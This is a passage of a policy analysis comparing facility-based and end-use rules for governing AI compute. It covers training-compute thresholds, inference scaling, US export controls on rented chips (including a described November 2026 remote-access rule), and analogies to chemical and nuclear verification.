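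*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers an inference threshold for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and rejects it as insufficient. Several agents can work on a problem in parallel, and one agent can store partial results for another to use later, so it's hard to say where one job ends. Inference is also hard to separate from training when an agent keeps learning while it works. After enough learning, the agent may need little computing to solve a problem that once took a lot.

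None of the main training-compute regimes counts inference. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order of 2023 and the UK's voluntary approach do not address it. The state laws also leave it out, because their definitions count only the operations used to make a model.

### How extra computing weakens a training threshold

The omission of inference matters more now that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason through more steps, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, roughly equates multiplying inference by ten with multiplying pretraining by five (0.7 of a power of ten). On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP.

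Using far more compute at inference is practical for a small number of important problems. A model with 40 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP to train. Using 10,000 times the usual compute for one of its 1,000-token answers takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than a quarter of an hour on one H100 at full theoretical speed. The EU would normally class the model as general-purpose because its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but the stricter duties that start at 10^25 would not apply. The model would fall outside the California and New York laws, and none of the three laws would count the extra inference.

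The conversion is only a rule of thumb, and Ord warns against relying on it too heavily. Extra inference helps most with mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer. With many methods, more computing eventually adds little, although developers have been raising the point at which this happens. Ord wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. Training kept growing, as Bertuzzi's report of tens of models about to pass 10^25 indicates. The EU's threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, and it can miss a smaller model that uses a lot of inference compute.

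The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. The EU and California both count it, so a developer can't escape the rules by moving its spending there from pretraining. But Ord describes a cycle in which a developer gives a model extra inference, trains a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeats the process. Each new model starts out more capable than the last, and the developer's compute total depends on which earlier steps the law counts. The EU's exception for parent models in distillation could leave out much of that compute.

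Ansari also reports three ways to stay under a training threshold that don't depend on extra inference: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a trained model. Some of these would fail under the EU's method, which also counts the compute used to train the weights a developer builds on. They could still work where a law or a regulator counts only the newest training run.

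Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover more of the models that should be regulated, but officials would have to judge how well a model uses extra computing. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add separate controls on how companies run their models. That seems the better use of thresholds, because a training total helps identify companies that deserve attention but is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular use is.

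### Export rules based on purpose

A rule triggered by end use doesn't need a numerical threshold. US export law has long contained "catch-all" controls, which can apply to any item because of what the recipient will do with it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that an item may be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same controls cover "support" from US persons, such as a contract or a service, even if nothing crosses a border.

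On May 13, 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, applied these controls to rented compute. In its policy statement, BIS (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable such uses in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It listed three acts that may require a license when the company or person involved has the necessary knowledge:

1. Exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those places.
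2. Changing the use or the user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they train models for such companies. Export law calls this an "in-country transfer", although the chips may never leave their racks.
3. Providing support or services, as a US person, that may assist such training.

The second act is closest to what a compute broker does, because a new rental contract can change the user overnight. The statement made only a narrow exception, limited to military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, to BIS's older position that its rules didn't cover cloud computing. The three acts also concern only training, so the statement offers little guidance on a Chinese company that rents chips abroad to run a finished model.

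BIS set no minimum size for a training run. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, it advised extra checks on data centers that can supply more than 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. Under this guidance, a data center's capacity is evidence of its likely use but doesn't trigger the duty by itself.

The statement doesn't make clear whether an exporter must know the model's purpose or only where the customer is headquartered. It begins by requiring knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but each of the three acts mentions only knowledge that the training is for a company headquartered in one of the listed places. An exporter could know that and have no idea what the model is for. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the guidance gives exporters "knowledge", since BIS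 has now told them about the danger. BIS may argue a case that way, but a general warning is weak evidence of what one exporter knew about one customer. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* points out that the documents are not official rules. Companies still have reason to heed them, because BIS says it may put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US goods, even if the company has broken no rule.

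### What counts as knowledge

The catch-all controls define knowledge as the supercomputer control does, to include awareness that a fact is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out, even if nobody there ever stated the fact in writing or aloud.

In practice, the question often depends on red flags, which are signs that a sale isn't what it appears to be. BIS's general list includes a customer's reluctance to explain how it will use a product, and a product that doesn't fit the customer's business. If a two-year-old company with no cloud customers orders 5,000 H100s, the seller has to ask why before shipping them. If the answers leave doubt, the seller should hold the order or apply for a license.

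Under BIS's long-standing guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer tells it. But the exporter may not "self-blind", as BIS puts it. A seller that tells its staff not to ask who will rent the chips, or asks a customer to leave the names out of its emails, has created evidence against itself. A company that knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur must not go ahead with the transaction. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* adds that this prohibition also covers financing, so a bank or leasing firm may also be at risk.

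The standard works against careless and cynical sellers. It does much less about a seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies. It also rewards some kinds of distance from the final user, since a company that sells through a distributor may have no sign of who that user is. A prosecutor would have to show that the company used the distributor to avoid knowing, and companies have plenty of ordinary commercial reasons to use one.

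### Who can see the training run

End-use rules target the conduct that worries governments. A national weather service with 50,000 H100s has no duties under the AI Act for a model that only forecasts the weather, while a company that rents the same chips to train a large general-purpose model has the full set of duties. The US supercomputer definition would treat the two alike. Under end-use rules, a developer can't lower its compute total by moving to a smaller building or spreading its servers across a larger floor. Lawmakers can also exempt work they consider harmless, as the US remote-access rule of November 2026 does for recommender systems.

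But the developer holds most of the evidence. A cloud provider's records show the scale of a job, and technical monitoring may reveal something about the type of work. The provider can't see the number of parameters or tokens, the discarded data, or a second run on another company's hardware. The regulator usually knows even less, because it first hears about a model when the developer sends a notification. If the developer never sends one, officials have to learn of the model from a product launch, a leak or an employee.

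End-use triggers work much better for developers that operate openly than for those that hide. A large company that sells in Europe has revenue to lose, employees who may report it and a public product that experts can examine, so the Commission's powers give it good reason to count its training compute honestly. A company that trains in secret through a shell company faces few of these pressures. Export controls mainly target hidden developers, but they place the duty on a seller or cloud provider that may learn about the training only from its customer.

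California has begun to address the lack of outside evidence. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026) notes that current transparency duties consist mainly of statements that developers write themselves, and that a new state program for accredited auditors is voluntary. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether developers could know earlier that the law covers them, and whether anyone else could check.

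## The same cases under both kinds of rule

Facility-based and end-use rules produce different errors, which are easiest to see by applying one rule of each kind to the same cases. The five cases below and the two rules are hypothetical, although the rules borrow from the laws described above. Both rules are meant to identify anyone who trains a very large general-purpose model.

- **Facility rule:** An operator needs a permit before opening a site that will hold AI chips equivalent to 10,000 or more H100s, an aggregate TPP of about 158 million. The operator must tell the regulator what the site is for and open all of it to inspectors.
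- **End-use rule:** A developer must notify the regulator before it uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model.

A rule wrongly catches people if it subjects them to duties or inspections even though they train no such model. It wrongly misses a developer that trains one if the developer has no duties under the rule or can ignore them without anyone noticing.

### Five cases

A campus holds 12,000 H100s that an AI developer rents and 1,500 that a bank uses to detect fraud and model financial risk. Under the facility rule, the operator needs a permit for the whole campus, so inspectors can examine the bank's machines. Under the end-use rule, the bank has no duties, but the developer must notify the regulator. The developer's chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days at half their theoretical 16-bit speed. If the developer doesn't notify the regulator, officials won't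 be able to tell from the campus's electricity use. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from financial modeling, and that no published study measures how often they raise false alarms.

Officials let a colocation site open without a permit because its only tenant hosts websites on ordinary servers. Two years later the tenant leaves and an AI developer moves in with 12,000 H100s. The facility rule applies only when a site opens, so nobody has to report the change, even though the operator will notice the jump in electricity use. Conversely, a film studio that took over the chips at a permitted site would face inspections intended for an AI developer. Under the end-use rule the duty belongs to the developer, so a change of tenant makes no difference.

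An AI company uses 20,000 H100s to answer customers' questions by day and runs reinforcement learning on them at night, when demand falls. The facility rule covers this fleet, but it also covers an identical one that never trains anything. The end-use rule treats the two fleets differently, provided that the company tracks how much compute it uses for training. Eight hours a night at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed comes to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model that had already used 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass 10^25 on the sixth night. Outsiders would have little to notice, because the company adds no chips or buildings that night. Software can often tell training from inference by how each uses the hardware, but Ansari warns that this may get harder as the two become more alike.

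A university laboratory uses the university's 512 H100s to fine-tune a large model that a company has released. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to Ansari. If pretraining took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the earlier example, 1% of that would occupy the whole cluster for about 44 days at half its peak speed. Neither rule applies, which is right for ordinary research but wrong if the laboratory removes the model's safeguards.

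Small changes to either rule would make it cover the university. The 16-chip threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would cover this cluster and many others. An end-use rule would cover the university if it added the company's original training run to the laboratory's work, as one definition in California's law seems to do.

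The last developer owns no hardware and rents 12,000 H100s for a month from a cloud company whose site holds 50,000. The cloud company's permit describes the site as serving cloud customers, which is true whoever rents the chips. The developer has no duties under the facility rule, and if it rents through a reseller, the cloud company might not know its name. The end-use rule applies to the developer just as it would if it owned the chips, but officials who search for unreported developers by looking for their data centers won't find this one.

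| Case | Facility rule wrongly catches | Facility rule wrongly misses | End-use rule wrongly catches | End-use rule wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and AI developer on one campus | The bank | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, if it stays silent |
| Colocation site with a new tenant | A harmless tenant that replaces an AI developer | An AI developer that replaces a harmless tenant | Nobody | The developer, if it stays silent |
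| Inference fleet that trains at night | Identical fleets that only serve customers | Nobody | Nobody | The company, if it leaves out the night work |
| University that fine-tunes a large model | The university, if the threshold is 16 chips | The laboratory, if it removes safeguards | The university, if the original run counts | The laboratory, if it removes safeguards |
| Developer that owns no hardware | The cloud company's other customers | The developer | Nobody | The developer, if it stays silent |

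In every case the operator must act under the facility rule and the developer under the end-use rule. The facility rule's mistakes have several causes, and better drafting could fix some of them, for example by requiring operators to report new tenants. As written, the end-use rule gets nearly every case right. Most of its misses come from developers that don't report, and rewording the definition wouldn't change that, so the regulator needs evidence from someone other than the developer.

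A facility rule can supply some of that evidence. A permit gives officials an address, a chip count and an operator to question, even when it doesn't show who is training what. This is a good reason to use the two rules together, so that officials can start their inquiries at the building while the law regulates the developer's conduct.

### Timing, proof and burden

A facility rule can stop a project before any computing happens. A data center takes far longer to build than the 20 days in which 12,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP. Under a use rule, a regulator that took a month to answer a developer's notification could answer after the run had finished, unless the law made the developer wait.

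Lateness matters because a finished model is hard to withdraw. Sastry and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, someone with moderate expertise can use them without repeating the training. Scher and colleagues add that if a model could cause catastrophic harm in use, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. But officials who act early must judge a building before anyone knows everything it will be used for.

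The facts that a facility rule depends on are also easier to prove, because an inspector can count chips. Ansari considers physical inspection usable today, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Under an end-use rule, proof is easy when a developer keeps honest records and hard when it doesn't, because investigators then have to reconstruct the run from logs, bills and interviews.

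The facility rule burdens innocent users more, as the bank and the cloud company's other customers show. An end-use rule doesn't affect them until officials try to enforce it against developers that hide. Enforcement then requires checking what customers run, and Sastry and colleagues worry that customers may prefer the cloud companies least able to monitor them. Strict checks in one country could therefore send business to a country with laxer checks.

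### As chips and algorithms improve

Better algorithms weaken both rules at the same rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep catching models of the same ability, the facility threshold would have to drop from 10,000 H100s to about 1,100 after two years and 14 after six. The end-use threshold would have to drop from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^22 after six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same researchers.

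Better chips would bring smaller and smaller sites under the facility rule. They don't affect the use rule, because 10^25 operations is the same amount of training on any chip.

Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to put the strictest duties only on the leading developers, but the threshold should go down if the aim is to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability. A single threshold can't serve both aims, so a law needs to specify which one it is for. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the details of compute controls at least once a year, which would help only if the reviewers knew the threshold's purpose.

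### Chemicals: a ban on purposes, inspections of plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, already combines both kinds of rule. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to treat drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if somebody intends to attack people with it. The ban also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on a list.

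Intent is easy to lie about, so the type and quantity of a chemical must also fit its stated purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, and *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, explains that it protects against abuse of the intent test. A similar principle would work for compute. If a customer rented 12,000 H100s for a month and said they were for a local bank's chatbot, the cloud company would know the explanation was wrong without seeing the program.

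The convention's lists of chemicals help decide what governments must declare and which sites inspectors should visit. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 industrial facilities open to inspection in 2024 and carried out 200 inspections that year. Of those facilities, 4,441 were in a broad category of "other" chemical plants, and inspectors visited 137 of them, or 3%. At that rate, the average plant would receive a visit about once every 32 years. Inspectors took and analyzed samples in only six of the 200 inspections. They recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance, but asked for more information in declarations after 108 inspections.

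Records of shipments were less reassuring. Of the 807 transfers of listed chemicals that governments declared above the reporting threshold, 567 showed discrepancies. Bookkeeping may explain many of these, and a discrepancy doesn't prove that chemicals reached a weapons maker. But it suggests that cross-border records of rented compute may also be unreliable, especially since there is no shipment to compare them with.

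The inspections also burden people who have nothing to do with weapons. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that companies and universities working with certain toxic chemicals must provide information and admit inspectors. Officials deal with about 350 organizations a year. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that people could also make weapons outside declared plants, in small laboratories or even at home.

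*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI because it deals with plants that can serve both lawful and forbidden ends. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly combines a rule on facilities with limits on training. Developers could train freely up to 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring from there to 10^24, and could not go higher. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, far more than the OPCW's occasional visits.

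### Nuclear material: checking the design, then the stock

Under the most common type of nuclear safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects a government to send preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build it, and to describe the design before nuclear material arrives. The government must also report significant changes to the design or to how the facility operates. A similar reporting duty would have alerted officials to the colocation site's new tenant.

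Inspectors then check the material itself. The calculation is simple:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors measure 209 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. A small difference is normal in a plant that handles powders or liquids, because the measurements aren't exact. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also looks for a series of small removals that add up to that amount, much as nightly reinforcement learning can add up to a large training run.

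The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities for "purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. A law on compute could likewise make it a violation for a large declared cluster to do substantial work that its operator and customers can't explain. The regulator would then not have to prove which model somebody had trained.

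The accounting carries over to chips, which are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can check whether a site has the 12,000 H100s it should have. But Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium. Inspectors can weigh and test enriched uranium after it leaves the centrifuge. Computation leaves no comparable material, so a chip that trained a model all month can look the same as one that sat idle.

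The nuclear calculation works poorly for computation. In 30 days, 12,000 H100s could theoretically perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits. If the operator reports using half of that capacity, about 1.5 × 10^25 operations are unaccounted for. They may never have happened, since real workloads run well below theoretical speed, or they may have trained a model above the EU's threshold. Logs or meters could narrow the gap, but inspectors would have no physical stock to check those records against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards but have no equivalent method for detecting harmful behavior by an AI system in advance.

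Even good accounting covers only the places that inspectors know about. In the 1990s the IAEA had to strengthen its system after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had accepted full safeguards. It had mainly checked whether governments' declarations were correct, and now had to check whether they were also complete. The reforms led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more information and access. A register of data centers would have the same weakness, and AI chips don't give off radiation that could reveal them at a border.

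All this takes people and money. In 2018 the IAEA had about 275 inspectors, who carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker thought governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority. Baker expected the gap to shrink if the risks became more pressing.

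More inspectors couldn't recover a leaked model. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original and every chip in place.

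## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that needed a US license to buy H100s could rent them in another country without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026, with a rule that combines facility-based and use-based triggers. Whether the rule covers an AI chip depends on which data center it goes to, how much computing power that data center supplies to certain customers, and where those customers or their ultimate parents are headquartered. The rule also exempts one kind of workload.

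### Why renting wasn't exporting

US export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or change hands abroad. In its opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside those controls. Similarly, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

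BIS was much stricter about purchases than about rentals. Since November 2023, companies have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). In January 2025, the law firm Perkins Coie listed 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center, but it could rent the same chips in another company's data center there without one.

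The new rule leaves the old opinions in place. The license is still for exporting powerful chips, sending them from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country, but a plan to rent the chips to certain customers can now make a license necessary. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, uses shorthand when it reports that the rule treats remote access to the chips as an export.

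BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which means it took effect at once and the public can comment afterward, in this case until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout in place of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. According to a footnote, an executive order requires agencies to make this substitution.

### Who needs a license, and when

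The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that:

- the chips will be used in a data center;
- the data center will provide direct or indirect access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP; and
- the access will be "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

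Suppose a Norwegian data center company orders 4,000 H100s from a server builder in Taiwan. US law can cover this sale between two foreign companies because it extends to chips made abroad with US technology. If the builder knows that a subsidiary of a Beijing AI company has reserved 1,000 of the chips (an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million), the builder needs a license before it ships them. If the Norwegian company has no such customer and no plans for one, the builder can ship without a license under this section.

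A year later, the Norwegian company agrees to rent 1,000 chips to the same subsidiary. As in BIS's policy statement of May 2025, the new use counts as a transfer, so the Norwegian company now needs the license. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule therefore covers later changes in use, which facility rules miss if they apply only when a site opens.

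The rule also covers indirect access, such as when the subsidiary rents through a reseller. But the Norwegian company must still have knowledge of who is behind the reseller. It can't avoid asking, since the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers.

The control covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Under the *de minimis* provisions, US export rules often don't apply to foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on those provisions here, so the rule still covers a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip.

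Services that began before the rule raise a different problem, because the chips are already abroad and their use isn't changing. A data center that was already supplying covered customers above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". Because these restrictions would affect the data center's next order of chips, they should worry a growing cloud company, which needs new hardware every year, much more than a company that already has all the chips it wants.

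BIS will decide license applications case by case. This is milder than the 2022 supercomputer control, under which the government presumes it will refuse most applications. It also lets officials approve harmless projects. A Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for reading X-rays needs a license, just as a military contractor does, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and not on the model's purpose.

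Because the rule depends on headquarters, its wording doesn't cover a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent, even if the same engineers go on training the same model. This is lawful avoidance if the move is genuine.

### How much computing 12 million TPP buys

The threshold is low compared with the size of the largest AI data centers. Exceeding it takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 1.1 MW, roughly 2% of the 50 MW in New York's moratorium order. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $13 million a year to rent, which many medium-sized AI companies spend.

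It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A customer could rent at most 333 of them without exceeding the threshold.

Dividing 12 million by a bit length of 8 gives the speed that the threshold represents:

12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second

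At 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, the 758 chips would perform about 6 × 10^17 operations per second and take about 193 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, they would take more than a year. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take them about five years even at 8 bits. To train it in 100 days, a developer would need about 14,000 H100s, more than 18 times the 758-chip threshold.

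So the threshold is far below the size of the largest training runs. It makes more sense given the chips' other uses. The same 758 chips could fine-tune that model with 1% of its original training compute in less than three weeks. Running the finished model, they could in principle produce about 65 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day, although inference often achieves less than 40% of a chip's theoretical speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's preamble that it wants to prevent "training or running" advanced models, and 758 H100s are enough to run a sizable commercial service.

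TPP is an odd measure for this purpose because it takes no account of time. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would be far above the threshold, but at 40% of theoretical speed it could perform only about 7 × 10^23 operations. A company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay below the threshold and, at the same speed, could perform 3.5 × 10^25, about fifty times as many. The second company could train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, and the company renting it the chips wouldn't need a license under section 744.24.

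A limit on total operations would work better against customers who use fewer chips for longer. But before the computing begins, an exporter has to decide whether it needs a license, and at that point it can find out how many chips a contract covers much more easily than how many operations the customer will perform.

### Does the threshold count customers together?

Suppose a Japanese data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. Whether the data center needs a license depends on whether the rule counts each customer's compute separately or adds up the compute of all covered customers at a site.

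The rule's introduction supports both readings. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes access for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Other passages refer to supplying "companies". The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley Rein's uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's uses "companies" and describes the limit as applying to access at a single data center or several linked ones.

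If each customer's use is counted separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of fifty unrelated Chinese customers, 35,000 chips in all, without a license under this section. If their use is counted together, it could rent only 757 to all of them, and a small new customer could push the whole site over the limit. The combined count fits the word "aggregate" and the rule's focus on data centers somewhat better, and an operator that wants to be safe will use it. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the counting method as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for covered customers separate from the rest.

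### Does using a model count as using the chips?

Many companies use AI without renting chips, by sending questions to someone else's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request work from another. The chips process the customer's requests, but the customer can't choose which program they run or use them to train its own model.

The rule's broad phrases "direct or indirect access" and "to or for", and its stated aim of restricting the running of advanced models, support an argument that API use counts. The argument against is that the rule is about access to computing power, and an API customer gets access to a model instead. The preamble also mentions "connected cloud computing", which describes rented servers more naturally than chatbot answers.

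Even on the broad reading, most API customers would be far below the threshold. A customer that bought 10 million answers a day from the 400-billion-parameter model would use the equivalent of about 117 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, with an aggregate TPP of 1.9 million. The question matters for the largest customers and for any that pay a provider to reserve hundreds of chips for their requests alone, an arrangement that looks much more like a rental even if the contract doesn't call it one.

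By contrast, a Chinese developer that rents chips abroad to run its own model has access to the computing power itself, so the rule applies above the threshold even if everyone using the model lives in Brazil.

### An exemption for recommendations

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that a website shows to each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the systems used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says they don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent thousands of H100s in Japan to recommend shoes, but the provider needs a license above the threshold if the retailer uses them for a chatbot.

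This is an end-use test within a rule that otherwise depends on capacity and nationality. It exempts a large and mostly harmless business, but it requires the data center's operator to know what the customer is running, which can change whenever the customer loads a different program. A retailer might also combine exempt and non-exempt uses in one system that recommends shoes and answers questions about them.

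An operator that doesn't inspect workloads has to rely on what the customer tells it, though it can spot an implausible claim from the number of chips. Morrison Foerster also says that existing data centers need to examine how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline.

### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires companies to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that chips sent there are more likely than normal to be diverted to someone other than the declared buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

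Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the company supplying the chips reports the transaction. They are not exempt from section 744.24. The two requirements work separately, as some hypothetical cases show:

| Case | License under the five-country rule | License under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company installs 64 H100s for a local hospital | Needed | Not needed |
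| A US cloud company installs 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for American customers | Not needed, if the supplier reports | Not needed |
| The same cloud company plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Beijing AI company | Not needed, if the supplier reports | Needed |
| A Japanese company rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for recommendations | Not needed | Not needed |
| A Japanese company rents 500 H100s to each of two Chinese AI companies | Not needed | Depends on how the threshold counts |

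The Malaysian hospital's supplier has the heavier burden, although the Beijing company is the customer US officials worry about. The exemption makes sense if US-owned companies are easier for those officials to supervise. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, because local companies must wait for a license before installing the same chips.

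Governments that host data centers also face pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. A host country could face these consequences because of what private companies do on its territory.

The rule also covers chips that a company designs itself and has made at a foreign factory. Factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The new rule gives designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without such a check, a company that couldn't buy or rent NVIDIA's chips might have its own made and install them in a third country.

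Finally, the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the closest allies were exempt from licensing, most other countries could expect approval, and China and the rest of the lowest tier could expect refusal. Middle-tier countries had quotas. According to Perkins Coie, the standard quota was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it through an agreement with the US government.

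The old quota and the new threshold are hard to compare by their numbers because they limit different things. The quota limited how many chips a whole country could receive, regardless of who used them. The threshold limits how much computing power a data center, wherever it is, can supply to certain foreign customers. Switzerland, which was in the middle tier under the quota, can now receive any number of chips as long as none of those customers gets more computing power than the threshold allows. The threshold targets Chinese use more precisely, but unlike the quota, it depends on knowing who the customers are.

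The end of the Diffusion Rule also removes its export classification for model weights. If a Chinese company trains a model abroad on fewer than 758 H100s, that control can no longer apply when it copies the weights home.

### Reasons and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that access to advanced chips could help China with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms, and that a model trained on a rented chip is as useful for these purposes as one trained on a chip its developer owns. This is hard to dispute, but a rented chip stays in another country, where the operator can switch it off and a government can demand records. Neither is possible once the chip is in China. Refusing to rent gives up this influence over the customer, which is a reason to grant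 some licenses with conditions.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, supports the rule and said it closes loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's government objects to the rule. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would respond if the United States acted unilaterally.

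The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Those assertions could be expensive for operators that rented out chips. One likely dispute is over the word "for" in the 2023 requirement, which covered chips that were "for" a company headquartered in China. If an operator bought 5,000 H100s to fill a contract with one Chinese customer, officials could argue that the chips were for that customer and that the seller had needed a license. The operator could answer that it bought and kept the chips itself, and that BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

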